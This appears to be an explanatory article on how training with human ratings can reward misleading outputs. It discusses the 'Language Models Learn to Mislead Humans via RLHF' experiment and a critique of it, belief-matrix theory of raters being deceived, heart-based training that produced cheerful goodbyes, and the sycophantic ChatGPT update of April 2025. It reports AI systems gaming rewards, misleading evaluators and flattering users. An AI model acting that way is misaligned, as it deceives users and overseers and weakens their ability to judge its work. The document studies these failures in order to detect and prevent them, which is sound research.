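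Filtering out responses that draw complaints does more damage when users complain more about the sound response than the flawed one. Suppose a chatbot can't answer a certain kind of question. Half the time it admits this, and 20% of those replies draw complaints from disappointed users. The other half of the time it makes up an answer, and 10% of those replies draw complaints. Each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a made-up answer by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. After ten rounds, made-up answers have grown from 50% to 76% of responses, while the complaint rate has fallen.

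Reinforcement learning can go further than filtering, because it can make responses common that the starting model almost never produced. The calculation above can't predict how much further, so experiments are needed to find out.

### How often evaluators accepted wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, with reinforcement learning, and had people judge output from before and after the training without knowing which version they were seeing.

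In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to pick the right one of two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words. They could see the passage, the answer the model chose and its argument for it. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements. Each task used 250 questions, and the researchers knew the right answers.

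The reading model was trained once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of answers to these questions, and once with a reward model that had learned from choices on Chatbot Arena. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Implied sensitivity, before → after |
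|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59% → 35% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53% → 30% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70% → 52% |

The last column is 100% minus the share of wrong answers accepted, so any failure to accept counts as a complaint. This slightly overstates how often evaluators caught wrong answers, because "I'm not sure" counted as a rejection. Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that the models had improved.

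Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so easier questions don't explain the rise. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes in the reading task for both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three set-ups, so the result doesn't come from a few careless people.

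For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the models with a correct reward, given only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. Evaluators judged a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage. The evidence from the reading task is weaker than it looks, though. The reward there ignored the model's arguments, which were often unconvincing, so evaluators often answered "unsure". They may have accepted fewer wrong answers without getting any better at spotting them. In the programming task, evaluators did become better calibrated.

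### A dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examine the experiment's code and argue that much of the effect comes from faults in the set-up. In the reading task, the model received only the beginning of each passage, cut to less than 500 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the passage, so they could hardly reward correct answers. In the programming task, the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

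When Chandna and colleagues reran the original reading set-up with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then switched to Llama 3.1, let the model reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. With Llama 3.1 and shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

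According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considers the limited information part of the design, because people with little time can't check long passages either. That is reasonable to study, but the 2024 paper presents its set-up as standard practice and doesn't mention the shortened passages. A developer seems unlikely to deliberately train a model on questions it can't answer.

The criticism makes the study a poor guide to how much ordinary training raises acceptance of wrong answers. It doesn't invalidate the evaluators' judgements, which real people made about real outputs. The experiment still shows what can happen when a reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the model has little chance of being right, like the chatbot above that can't answer certain questions. A model that can earn approval by being right, as in the corrected run, may mostly do so.

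Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it is still unknown whether people would have accepted a larger share of the remaining wrong answers. The rise in accuracy to 72% doesn't settle this, because in the table of three training rounds, sensitivity fell by more than half in the first round while the model was getting better. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a later study, still treats Wen and colleagues' experiment as the closest earlier result to its own. It points out that the difference between an answer that looks sourced and one that is sourced shows only when someone checks.

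### Scoring what the rater believes happened

In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, and the raters approved. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a mathematical theory of such cases, in which raters score what they believe happened, given what they could observe.

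A belief matrix records those beliefs. Each row is something the rater might see, each column is something that might have happened, and each entry is the probability the rater assigns to it. For the robot hand, it might look like this:

| What the video shows | Grasped the ball | In front of the ball | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the ball | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hand away from the ball | 0 | 0 | 1 |

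Suppose a grasp is worth 10 to the rater and the other two outcomes are worth 0. The first video gets an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and the second gets 0. In matrix notation, the scores are B·G, where B is the belief matrix and G lists the true values. Lang and colleagues assume that raters' choices between videos follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to these expected scores.

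Ordinary reward learning ignores the matrix and assigns the score of 8 to whatever produced the video. A hand in front of the ball therefore gets the same score as a real grasp. If it is also easier to achieve, training will favour it.

Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of training can go wrong in two ways when what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If the truly best policy (way of behaving) doesn't get the raters' top score, any policy that does must, compared with the truly best one, either make raters overestimate its results more or give up some real value to stop raters underestimating them. The second failure is like a student spending a whole hour with a supervisor proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step. Neither failure, as defined, requires the system to intend anything. The result also covers DPO, because DPO learns from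 the same judgements.

A developer who knew the belief matrix could try to work backwards from scores to values. Write g for the value of a grasp and f for the value of a hand in front of the ball (in this example, f is not the false complaint rate), with a miss fixed at 0. The first video gives one equation:

0.8g + 0.2f = 8

The true values, g = 10 and f = 0, fit this equation, but so do g = 7.5 and f = 10, which would make blocking the camera better than grasping the ball. Adding 1 to g and subtracting 4 from f never changes the score, so collecting more ratings cannot settle which values are right. Lang and colleagues call the set of these undetectable changes the ambiguity. In tasks with many steps, it includes only changes that could come from giving each state of the world its own reward.

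A different view can settle the question. Suppose a second camera leaves the rater undecided, with a belief of 0.5 for each outcome, and the rater gives that video a 5. Then 0.5g + 0.5f = 5, and the two equations have only one solution, g = 10 and f = 0. The second view only has to produce different beliefs, even if it doesn't reveal what happened.

Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the assumed matrix cause only small errors in the values, provided there is no ambiguity. The size of the errors in the values depends on how different the views are. If the developer thinks the first row is 0.75 and 0.25, the two cameras give g = 11 and f = −1, which is close to the true values. If the second camera had produced beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3, and so a score of 7, the same mistake would give g = 13 and f = −7.

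Lang and colleagues tested the idea on two toy software-installation tasks with a simulated rater. Accounting for the belief matrix produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. The fourth failed because of ambiguity, and they attributed one of the three successes to luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too.

An invented source misleads raters in the same way as the robot hand placed between the camera and the ball. A rater who sees only the text can't tell a convincing fake from a real source, so their scores can't show how much they would mind a fake. Access to a library catalogue would let them check whether the source exists, just as a second camera would let them check whether the hand was holding the ball.

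Nobody can write down a rater's beliefs about everything a complex system might have done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as how well sourced an answer seems. If a rater praises an answer because they think it is well sourced, the developer can credit the praise to good sourcing instead of to the answer itself. The ambiguity in the feedback disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough, across what they see, to cover every combination of features that can occur. The developer doesn't need the rater's exact list of features, as long as the model of the rater's beliefs can represent everything the true one can. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

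Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reaches a related result for comparisons by raters who pay limited attention. The log-odds of a choice are η + β × Δ, where Δ is the true difference in value, β is how much of it the rater takes in, and η is a pull towards one response for other reasons, such as its format. If raters split evenly, their choices alone can't show whether the responses are equally good or the difference is large but hard to see.

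Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters choose correctly in every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 52% of the time and A to C 55% of the time, but they prefer B to C 73% of the time because that difference is obvious. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 107 times and B wins 121 times, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks B first.

### Training on hearts

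Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, treating a missing heart as negative feedback. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested them on live users. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Average helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
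|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The increase in hearts is real, though for the middle version the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active a week later, which is a reason to think hearts reflect satisfaction. But that is a correlation, and Han and colleagues didn't report whether the new versions kept more users.

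The model's tone became more cheerful. In the version with the highest weight, its helpfulness score from a reward model trained on expert judgements fell by 16%. That version also sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeated its goodbyes when a user typed something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one.

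The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. If the additional goodbyes also drew hearts at twice the average rate, an increase of about 2 percentage points in their share of messages would raise hearts by only about 2%. The cheerful tone is a more likely cause of the rest. The version with the highest weight gained 28 hearts per 100,000 messages and said goodbye in about 2,100 more of them.

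Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. One would expect this if users give hearts to answers they believe are correct. The separate helpfulness and safety rewards limited the damage but didn't prevent it. They suggest that later work reward predicted hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, so that a friendly goodbye can't make up for an unhelpful answer.

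### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A few weeks before Meta's study, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It finished the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't report how much each change contributed, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause.

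OpenAI's pre-release tests shared some of the training's weaknesses. The update did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the pre-release evaluations tracked flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people seldom complain about flattery, a test based on their ratings will miss the problem that training on their ratings makes worse.

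Some expert testers did say that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision. It has since said it will add tests for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

Chandna and colleagues doubt the 2024 experiment but accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. They distinguish this from training on paid annotators' judgements. The distinction is fair, but annotators also miss flaws.

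### Measuring sensitivity again after training

A developer should remeasure sensitivity after each round of training, because the old figure was measured on a mix of flaws that the model no longer produces. In the example with broken tables, an audit of 200 silent responses after the first round would find about 21 flawed ones. With a complaint rate of 3.3%, that gives a sensitivity of about 25% and a flaw rate of about 14%, instead of the 5.3% that the old sensitivity implies.

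The audit has to use the current model's responses. A fixed set of 200 broken tables and 100 invented sources would give a sensitivity of 63% after every round, because the raters haven't changed. It can show whether raters have become more tired or more careful, but not whether the model's flaws have become harder to spot. If Wen and colleagues had tested their evaluators on the original model's wrong answers each time, they would have missed the fall in sensitivity.

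Developers who use comparisons may also need to collect more of them. In Xing's model, the number of choices needed to tell which of two responses is better grows with 1/(β²Δ²). If training removes the obvious differences and raters notice half as much of those that remain, the developer needs about four times as many choices. It may be cheaper to raise β by giving each rater more time or better tools.

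An automatic detector can safely replace the audit only if the developer has tested it on the current model's errors. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It detected flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the model Wen and colleagues had trained. The later citation study interprets this as the probe failing to transfer between tasks, so a probe trained on the right examples might still work.

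The reward model also needs new data. If it was trained on the first round of complaints, it mostly detects broken tables, which the model being trained has almost stopped producing. Further training against it will do little to reduce invented sources, however high the scores go. The developer can add the flaws found in each audit to the reward model's training data, except those held back for testing.
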